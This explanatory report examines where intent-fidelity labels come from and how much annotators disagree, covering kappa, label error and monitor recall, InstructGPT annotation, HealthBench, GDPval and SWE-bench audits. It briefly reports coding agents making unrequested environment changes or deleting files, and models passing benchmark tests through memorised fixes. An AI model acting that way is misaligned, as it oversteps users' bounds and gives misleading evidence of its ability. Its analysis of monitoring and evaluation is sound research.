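# Ground-truth labels for intent fidelity: where they come from and how much annotators disagree

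## What an intent-fidelity label is and how agreement is measured

Intent fidelity is how well an AI system's response or action served what the user wanted, including what the prompt left unsaid. Developers record it as labels, which are verdicts that a person or a model attaches to individual responses. They use the labels to train and score language models and to calibrate monitors, which are automated systems that check a model's responses during use and flag those likely to have failed the user. The ground-truth label is the verdict a developer treats as correct for these purposes, though it may be wrong.

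*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks, "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose one response describes antioxidants and mental alertness and concludes that a few cups a day suit most adults, while another explains what caffeine does to blood pressure and advises keeping intake low. Both are competent. If the user is healthy and curious, the correct label favors the first response, because the second addresses a worry they do not have. If the user has hypertension, the correct label favors the second. The user knows which case applies, but an annotator can't tell from reading the exchange.

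The coffee question is underspecified because it leaves out information needed to tell which response would serve the user. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates this from ambiguity. An ambiguous request has several readings that a careful reader can find in the text. An underspecified one poses a clear problem but omits facts about the case, and its wording doesn't show that anything is missing. Malaviya and colleagues instead count ambiguity ("What is a transformer?") as one kind of underspecification. By either definition, such requests are common in the data that researchers use to compare models. Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, and three language models unanimously classified 1,881 of them, a little over half, as needing more context.

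### Literal words, general quality and this user's intent

Three questions about a response are easy to confuse: whether it followed the literal words of the request, whether it was good in general, and whether it served this user's intent.

An annotator needs only the prompt to check whether a response follows its literal words. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) studies failures to do this, which it calls "intent hallucination", where the response skips part of a query or answers a part that the user never wrote. An annotator who knows enough about the subject can also judge general quality, which covers accuracy, clarity and completeness for a typical reader. Only judging intent requires knowledge of the person asking. The antioxidant answer follows the prompt's words and is good in general, but it fails a user with hypertension.

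When these questions are measured separately, the answers can differ widely. *AURA* (2026) describes an agent that tries to infer unstated needs, and has a model score each response once for the literal question and once for the need behind it. On 100 queries built to hide a need behind a literal question, a version of the system that took the queries literally scored 0.22 out of 1 for the hidden need, against 0.80 for the version that inferred intent. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the actions of coding agents when it tested whether they stayed within the bounds of a task. Claude Code missed the stated objective in 1% of code-generation tasks but made unnecessary changes to the execution environment in 9.8%. A user may never think to write down a limit on such changes.

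An intent-fidelity label records whether the response gave the user what they intended, not whether the model understood them, so a lucky guess counts as a success. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) study understanding in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. They point out that a model can give a reasonable answer by continuing a familiar phrase, without inferring the intent. They therefore test whether a model responds consistently to paraphrases of one request and differently to requests with different aims.

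### Forms and sources of labels

The simplest label is a yes-or-no answer to whether the response failed the user. A failure is called "positive", as in a medical test, because a monitor looks for failures. For example, Do and colleagues give each agent run a yes-or-no label for each of eleven kinds of misbehavior, such as deleting a file without being asked.

A label can also be a point on a scale, often 1 to 5. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks generated from recordings of real sessions, rates each task as faithful to the recorded person's intent, drifted or unrelated. Converting such a scale to a yes or no requires a cut-off, which here means deciding whether "drifted" counts as failure.

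In a comparison, the annotator chooses between two responses, sometimes with the option of a tie. This only ranks the responses, so the annotator may prefer one coffee answer even if both assume a healthy reader and fail the user with hypertension.

The most detailed labels have a separate verdict for each requirement. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, breaks what the user wants into hidden intents and records whether the agent resolved each one or the user had to state it.

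Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, offers evidence that a single score for the whole response hides missing requirements. Peng uses "intent fidelity" more narrowly, to mean how well a response matches a full written specification of the task. Peng wrote specifications with eight parts (audience, purpose, method and so on), deleted one part at a time from the prompt, and had a model score the outputs both as a whole and part by part. The model gave 58.6% of 634 English outputs and 25.7% of 1,440 Chinese outputs 5 out of 5 overall even though they fell short on the parts. One output received a 5 with its target audience entirely missing. The human check was small, with two raters and 60 outputs, but the raters gave an average of 3.1 to the 25 outputs that the model had scored 5 overall despite such shortfalls.

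Labels also differ by who gives them. A first-party label comes from the user who made the request. Any other person or model gives a third-party label and must infer what the user wanted. Hired annotators are crowdworkers or contractors paid to label other people's requests. Domain experts, such as physicians or programmers, bring knowledge of the subject that most hired annotators lack. Some developers infer labels from what users do next, such as rephrasing or abandoning the request. Model judges are language models that developers prompt or train to label in place of a person. A rubric, which is a set of written criteria with a scale, can guide any of these judgments.

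### Percent agreement and kappa

Developers usually cannot look up what the user wanted, so they commonly test labels by giving the same items to two or more annotators and comparing their labels. Percent agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way.

For example, two annotators might each read the same 1,000 responses and flag 50 as failures. If they flag the same 25 responses and each flags another 25 that the other passes, both pass the remaining 925. They agree on 25 + 925 = 950 responses, or 95%.

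Much of that agreement would arise by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that chance agreement rises when there are fewer categories to choose from and when one category dominates, which makes raw percentages hard to compare across studies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.95. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the annotators labelled independently, each at their usual flagging rate. Each annotator flags 5% of items, so by chance they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the items and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which gives Pₑ = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47, meaning the annotators achieved a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

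There is no settled answer to whether 0.47 is good. It counts as moderate on Landis and Koch's widely used scale, but *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of model judges, reserves "moderate" for 0.6 to 0.8. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

Two measures related to kappa are also common in the literature. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators by averaging agreement over pairs and estimating chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, and according to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), it works with any number of annotators, any type of scale, and data with missing labels.

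### Why rare failures distort both statistics

When failures are rare, percent agreement makes annotators look more consistent than they are. If one of the two annotators were replaced by someone who passed every response unread, the other would still flag 50 responses and the pair would still agree on the remaining 950. Percent agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would drop to 0. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) explains that raters can score highly by agreeing on the common negative cases, without any consensus on the positive ones.

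Kappa, by contrast, is too sensitive to small changes in agreement when flags are rare. With chance agreement at 0.905, the denominator is only 0.095, so each percentage point of observed agreement moves kappa by about 0.105, compared with 0.02 if each annotator had flagged half the responses. If each annotator flags five of 100 responses, kappa is 0.37 with two shared flags and 0.58 with three. With no shared flags, the annotators would still agree on 90% of responses, but kappa would be slightly negative. Kappa is undefined when both annotators give every item the same label. This happened in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text extraction, where both annotators gave every item the top mark on one measure.

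Kowalska and colleagues show the effect with veterinary data. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' left eyes, or 88%, but almost all the eyes were fit to pass, and kappa was 0.18 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.38. When the team rebalanced the table so that passes and fails were about equally common, keeping the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

A low kappa on rare failures can reflect real disagreement, although *AdversaBench* warns that kappa can also collapse when judges agree in substance on the hard cases. The way to check is to compute agreement separately for each category. For failures, the formula is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of responses both annotators flagged, b is the number only the first flagged, and c is the number only the second flagged. In the 1,000-response example, this gives 50% for failures and 97% for good responses.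 For the dog examiners, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on fails. In both cases, the low kappa reflected real disagreement about the rare category, which the overall percentage agreement had hidden.

Comparing annotators' totals also doesn't show how often they agree on individual items. In an audit of 150 tasks for *TerminalWorld*, one annotator judged 11 tasks less than faithful and another judged 17. From those totals alone, their agreement could be as low as 81% (kappa −0.10), if they flagged entirely different tasks, or as high as 96% (kappa 0.76), if the 17 tasks included all 11.

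### Error rates of labels and monitors

Agreement measures compare annotators' labels with each other, but describing annotators' errors requires comparing their labels with the truth. The table below therefore uses an invented set of 1,000 responses, 50 of which are known to have failed the user.

| | Real failures | Good responses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as failures | 40 | 19 |
| Labelled as good | 10 | 931 |
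| Flagged by the monitor | 35 | 38 |
| Not flagged by the monitor | 15 | 912 |

Prevalence is the share of all responses that are real failures, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Label sensitivity is the share of real failures that the labelling process labels correctly, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Label specificity is the share of good responses that it labels correctly, here 931 of 950, or 98%. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on kappa, also describes evaluators by their probabilities of placing a case in the right category. Label noise is the set of differences between recorded and correct labels, and this table has 29 of them.

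A monitor gives each response a score and flags those at or above a threshold. Its recall is the share of real failures that it flags, here 35 of 50, or 70%. Its false-positive rate is the share of good responses that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate.

A developer usually lacks the information in the table's columns. The developer sees 59 responses labelled as failures and calculates the monitor's recall against them, without knowing that 19 of them are good. How much this distorts the recall depends heavily on prevalence.

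### Agreement without correctness

If two annotators give different yes-or-no labels for whether a response served a particular user, one of them is wrong. The pair in the worked example differ on 50 responses, so they have made at least 50 mistakes between them. They may have made more, because both could be wrong about any of the 950 responses they agree on.

The same agreement table can result from very different numbers of real failures. If the 25 shared flags are the only real failures, each annotator caught every failure and raised 25 false alarms. Prevalence is then 2.5% and label sensitivity is 100%. The table would be identical if 100 responses had really failed and each annotator had independently noticed half of them, with no false alarms. The annotators would share 25 flags, have 25 more each, and both miss the remaining 25. Prevalence would then be 10% and label sensitivity 50%.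 In both cases, percent agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.47.

Shared assumptions are worse because they can't be detected from agreement statistics. If 100 people send the coffee question, all receive the antioxidant answer, and 30 have hypertension, two annotators who both picture a healthy reader will pass all 100 answers. Percent agreement is then perfect, but label sensitivity is zero because the annotators miss all 30 failures. Artstein and Poesio point out that consistency is necessary for valid labels but doesn't guarantee them, since two observers may share a prejudice.

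The labeling procedure can reduce the risk but not remove it. In the *TerminalWorld* audit, each annotator wrote a one-sentence guess at the recorded person's intent before seeing the generated task, so the task could not shape the guess. But all three annotators were benchmark authors with years of terminal experience, and people with similar backgrounds may guess alike.

Adding annotators helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) describes a human consensus label as usually an aggregate of judgments rather than direct access to the truth, and cautions that agreement among several models does not imply independence. Models may well answer as if for a default kind of user. When Malaviya and colleagues had one model rate another's answers to underspecified questions, the answers appeared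 to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users best. This evidence is tentative, since human ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with the model's. Two judges that assumed the same default user as the answering model would both pass its answers.

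## Labels from hired annotators

Hired annotators judge responses to requests that other people wrote, and they usually can't ask those people what they wanted. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process from hiring to training.

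### How OpenAI labelled responses for InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and they looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They treated this as a soft cut-off and made the final choice subjectively. Of the 19 annotators who later answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree.

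Customers had typed about 80% of the prompts for the comparison data into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and annotators wrote the rest. The researchers asked annotators to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. According to the written instructions for the final evaluations, a helpful response answers "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", but it should not invent context. For example, a draft reply to an email shouldn't say that the user is free next weekend if the prompt doesn't mention it.

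Annotators were instructed to decide borderline cases by asking which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This rule replaces the user's preference with the annotator's. For example, a healthy annotator would choose the antioxidant answer to the coffee question, no matter who had asked it.

Annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the correct instruction or task. They then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, with ties allowed. Ranking K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt could supply 6 to 36 comparisons.

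The researchers answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room and rewrote confusing instructions. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so most guesses about intent had no second label to check them against.

The comparisons then trained a reward model, which scores responses and stands in for the annotators during later training. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

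−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the response the annotator preferred, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ converts the difference into a probability. The reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, even if both responses failed the user. The yes-or-no answer about following the task came closer to an intent-fidelity label. But Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers publish about such work, found no mention of any special use of the yes-or-no answers in training.

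### The annotator's guess and the user's purpose

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator, who saw only the prompt, may infer a different purpose from the one the user had, but they do not estimate how often this happened. They dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because annotators could not see where a prompt came from or how anyone would use the response, so answering it required too much speculation. Judging whether a response served the user can require just as much speculation, yet annotators' preferences remained the main measure of success.

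It was not always clear whose intent counted, either, because some customers were building products for other people. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

Skipping unclear prompts removes only some of the difficulty. Annotators marked about 8% of the prompts in the comparison data as ambiguous, whereas all three models in Malaviya and colleagues' study classified over half of the benchmark queries as needing more context. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the prompts and the questions asked about them differed. Still, the annotators' rate would be low if underspecified requests, such as the coffee question, looked clear to the people reading them.

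Some developers have annotators write the requests themselves, so that they don't have to guess someone else's intent. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic did this in a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, as did Meta for Llama 2. Each annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two responses to it. These are first-party labels in form, but the annotator made up the request for a paid job and may not have really needed the answer.

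### Agreement in three OpenAI studies

The InstructGPT annotators who produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a held-out group who produced none of it. OpenAI hired the held-out group from the same companies without giving them the screening test, so screening can't explain their higher agreement.

OpenAI's earlier studies used narrower tasks. In Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, annotators picked the best of four texts, which were either story continuations meant to have a positive tone or summaries of a Reddit post. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement. According to the appendix, annotators agreed with each other on 38% of the story items and 46% of the summaries, while pairs of authors agreed on 62% and 61%. In the appendix, agreement between authors and annotators is 44%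 for stories and 38% for summaries, but the main text gives 38% and 46%.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), annotators compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data and 73% in the final evaluation. Researchers agreed with each other on 73% of one set of comparisons. Researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest kind of comparison to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

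To make these results comparable, the last column below corrects them for chance with the kappa formula, assuming that annotators were equally likely to choose each option.

| Study and task | Who agreed | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, stories | Annotators | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Annotators | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
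| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Authors | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Annotators | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, varied requests | Training annotators | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, varied requests | Held-out annotators | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

On summaries, annotators' corrected agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.46 between the two studies, while the researchers' own hardly changed. OpenAI had tightened its procedures in the meantime. New annotators received paid training that showed them, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, drew 10–20% of each annotator's later questions from a shared pool to check consistency, and fired the weakest performers. The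 models and the number of options had also changed, so the new procedures may not explain the whole increase.

### From 73% agreement to accuracy

Agreement of 73% means that a second annotator would have reversed the label on about 27% of comparisons. Working out how often the labels are right takes further assumptions. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that each annotator finds it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

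p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so each annotator is right about 84% of the time. If three annotators vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

Stiennon and colleagues took a majority vote of three annotators on the comparisons that had enough labels, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This gain is smaller than the predicted rise in accuracy from 84% to 93%, but agreement also depends on the researchers' own mistakes. Under the same assumptions, 72% agreement implies that annotators and researchers are each right 83% of the time and that a vote of three is right 92% of the time. The vote should then agree with a researcher on 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%, of comparisons, which is very close to the measured 77%.

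It would be a mistake to conclude that the vote was right 92% of the time, because each assumption has problems.

**Equal difficulty.** The researchers' range of 65% to 80% shows that some comparisons were harder than others, which lowers the average accuracy implied by a given level of agreement. In the extreme case, all annotators get the easy 46% of comparisons right and guess at random on the other 54%. Agreement and accuracy are then both 73%, and voting doesn't help. The measured improvement from voting rules out that extreme, but 84% is still the highest average accuracy compatible with 73% agreement, and the true figure is probably lower.

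Majority voting may not correct a bad habit that annotators share. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarization model on annotators' choices, and it ended up copying whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time. Majority votes among three annotators still favored its summaries over human-written ones for 96% of posts. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

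**One right answer.** The researchers reached 95% agreement after discussion, which suggests that many of their disagreements were slips or misreadings they could resolve. But discussion also lets people settle on a shared convention, and the formula doesn't apply to verdicts reached together. Intent fidelity usually has a right answer, because the response either served the user or didn't, but readers may infer the wrong one from the prompt.

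The equation for p has a second solution, 0.16, which describes annotators who are usually wrong. The agreement rate is the same in both cases. Suppose that 20% of prompts mislead readers about what the user wanted, and that annotators choose correctly 16% of the time on those prompts and 84% of the time on the rest. They still agree on 73% of comparisons, but their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 70%. A majority vote of three annotators raises this only to 76%, and on the misleading prompts it lowers accuracy from 16% to 7%.

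The test by Stiennon and colleagues can't detect errors that annotators and researchers share. Researchers who read the same prompts would be misled in the same way, so the vote would still appear to bring annotators closer to the truth. This matters less for summaries, where annotators can read the whole post, than for requests that leave out the fact needed to tell what the user meant. Some later datasets, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, collect several labels per item, which reveals disagreement but not a mistake that every annotator makes.

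### How screening moves labels towards the developers' view

Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers removes careless ones, but it also removes careful ones who make different assumptions about the user. Suppose a screening test has 100 comparisons, 30 of which depend on an unstated fact about the user. Two candidates each match the researchers on 60 of the other 70. One makes the same assumptions as the researchers on all 30 and scores 90%. The other makes the opposite assumptions and scores 60%, which fails a 75% cut-off even if those assumptions fit more of the actual users. The remaining annotators will agree with the researchers more often, whether or not their labels are more accurate.

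Training and feedback also move annotators toward the researchers' standard. On one set of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, but the annotators had evidently learned the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers shared it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this influence, listing "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" among the preferences their model follows.

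Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this approach "extension" because annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne contrasts it with treating annotators' judgments as evidence about something independent of the designers, and places the 2022 Anthropic study in this second category. Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Coyne also argues that instructions often leave annotators unsure whose standard to apply, which may partly explain low agreement.

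A particular user's intent is a fact independent of the developer, so intent-fidelity labels should count as evidence in Coyne's sense. By that reasoning, developers should choose annotators for their ability to work out what users want. Comparing annotators' answers with the researchers' own is a good test of that ability only if the researchers know what the users wanted. The users' own judgments would be a better standard for comparison.

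The effect of screening annotators on the labels is uncertain. The unscreened annotators in the InstructGPT study preferred its responses to GPT-3's about as often as the screened ones did. Screening therefore did not change which model won, though it could still have changed many individual labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not make their reward model more accurate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, where removing annotators who answered inconsistently flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their filter measured inconsistency rather than disagreement with developers, and their labels concerned harm rather than intent, but the result shows that the choice of annotators can change the final labels.

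### What developers disclose about current practice

Developers have published much less about annotators since 2023. Chalkidis examined documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. OpenAI published nothing more about how it hires, selects or prepares annotators in its documents after InstructGPT, and the documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen had no such information. Google wrote that it considered demographic diversity for some of its Gemini data but did not describe screening. In 2023, Meta described detailed tests for Llama 2 annotators but did not make clear whether the people comparing responses had to take them. It gave no such information for Llama 3 or 4.

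Anthropic uses outside companies to find workers who choose preferred responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The passage also commits Anthropic to fair pay and safe working conditions. It does not cover how annotators qualify, what they learn about inferring intent or how often they agree.

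A developer that discloses nothing about data labor may sometimes be using fewer human labels. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), every company assessed in 2023 was opaque about data labor, and in 2024 several stated that they used no human labor to create training data. Chalkidis found that the most recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain how the companies used human labels, or whether they still did.

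Developers that do describe their methods still screen annotators by agreement. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, says that candidate annotators completed trial tasks, received individual reports on their errors and met in groups to reach a shared interpretation of the guidelines. Only those who agreed with expert labels often enough went on to label real data.

Other details come from leaks and the press. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a list of sources that workers at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, were allowed or forbidden to use when writing prompts and answers for Claude. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) reports that freelancers for Snorkel, another data-labelling company, followed written guidelines to compare code from two unnamed models and spent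 about an hour on each task. The freelancers all had software engineering backgrounds.

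## Labels from domain experts

Domain experts can find mistakes that crowdworkers miss. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), both groups rated answers, some of which contained factual errors. In the crowdworkers' accuracy ratings, short answers with several major errors scored 955 points, almost the same as the 963 for short correct answers. The experts were good at spotting the errors, though they missed some.

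Experts also know what people in a given situation usually need. A physician would recognize that the answer to the coffee question depends on blood pressure, and could mark down a response that doesn't mention it. But the physician can't tell from medical training whether this user has hypertension, so the physician's verdict is still a third-party label.

### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

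HealthBench is OpenAI's 2025 test of how well AI models handle conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own medical benchmark, the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something a response should or shouldn't do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. For the coffee question, a physician might write that the response should mention blood pressure. The model GPT-4.1 then checks which criteria a response meets.

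To check this grader, OpenAI also had physicians decide whether responses met 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Most cases (94%) had two physician judges, and the rest had a few more. If all the cases had two, percent agreement would be 77.5%. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65% and kappa about 0.36. Agreement is 85% on "met" and 51% on "not met", so when one physician decides that a response doesn't meet a criterion, a second agrees only about half the time.

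HealthBench scores its grader by macro F1, which for two raters is the average of those two category figures. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians scored against each other on the same data, and 0.698 for another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored against physicians. Both models therefore matched individual physicians about as well as other physicians did. This makes them reasonable substitutes for one more physician, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are correct.

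The reasons for the disagreement matter more for intent fidelity. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no clear answer. Disagreement rose to 28.0% where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, however, and differences in how strict individual physicians were had little effect.

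### Professionals' comparisons in GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare finished work. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a human-made deliverable for each. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. Other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and people for these 220 tasks, taking over an hour per comparison. Each occupation had at least five qualified professionals, but the paper doesn't give the total number of graders.

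The agreement score for two experts is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where each H is 1 if that expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. A tie against a clear preference therefore counts as half agreement. On average, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Two experts choosing at random with the same habits would score at least 50% on this measure, so the experts' agreement corrected for chance is at most 0.42.

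A model's deliverable can lose a comparison without failing the user. Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and asked other experts how bad they were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 48% were "acceptable but subpar". In the other 23%, the experts disagreed with the original verdict and rated the model's version better. By these ratings, a developer who labeled every loss a failure would be wrong about 70% of the time.

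GDPval's experts also had to do little of the guessing that intent-fidelity labels require, because the prompts contained the full context. Graders rated 89% of the published tasks as well-specified. When the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 performed worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. They did not report whether the shorter prompts also made experts agree less about what a good deliverable would be.

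### How developers screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether models can resolve issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads an issue and writes a code change, or patch. The patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests taken from the change that originally resolved the issue.

These tests can require things that were never mentioned in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a user who reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The project's developers had responded by retiring the setting, and the test required a warning in their exact wording, so a model that made the setting work would have failed.

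OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and, separately, on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Ratings of 2 and 3 counted as severe, and OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings. By this rule, 38.3% of tasks had vague descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

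Keeping the most severe rating catches more bad tasks but also discards more good ones. For example, if each of the three developers independently flagged 10% of sound tasks by mistake, the filter would discard 27% of sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted that the filter was probably too strict.

OpenAI's announcement gives no agreement rate, but a minimum can be calculated from later work. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) kept only tasks on which all three developers agreed, then removed some that looked mislabelled. That left 1,076 tasks for the question about descriptions and 833 for the question about tests, so the developers were unanimous on at least 63% and 49% of tasks, respectively. When three people split two to one on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees. Average agreement between pairs was therefore at least 76% on descriptions and 66% on tests.

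Models have had mixed success at reproducing these labels. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a model found between 10% and 40% of the tasks labelled vague, depending on the prompt. The label was hard to predict because a task received it if even one of three developers raised a concern. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that a tool called SPICE did better against majority labels on 110 tasks, matching 87.3% of the labels for descriptions and 68.5% of those for tests.

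### What later audits found

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, but many unfair tests remained after the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. For example, some tests required a function name that was not in the issue, and others checked for fixes to separate bugs.

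That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. But the best models had solved 80.9% of the tasks by then, so most of the remaining tasks could be flawed.

Three developers originally screened each of these tasks, and none of them gave it a severe rating. Their unanimous verdict was wrong for at least 82 of the 500 tasks. The later reviewers had an advantage because they knew that a strong model kept failing the tasks they were reviewing, which gave them reason to look for a cause.

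Aggarwal and Hu had two models judge whether the tests for each task in SWE-bench Verified required more than the task's description specified. On tasks with known labels, the models caught 89% of unfair tests and wrongly flagged 4% of fair ones. Across the whole benchmark, they flagged 23% of tasks. The 30 best coding systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

The researchers then had a model loosen the unfair tests, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because a looser test can accept incorrect code. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The original tests could also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted.

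OpenAI also found that every model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the issue for some tasks, so these must have been in the training data. A model that has memorized the fix can pass an unfair test without being able to infer what the test requires. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken. In that audit, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and judged 34.1% of the benchmark broken, compared with 27.4% for an automated review.

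### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

Even a fair test checks only part of what the people running a project want. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measured this gap in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, and merging one means accepting it.) METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what to merge, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 issues, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

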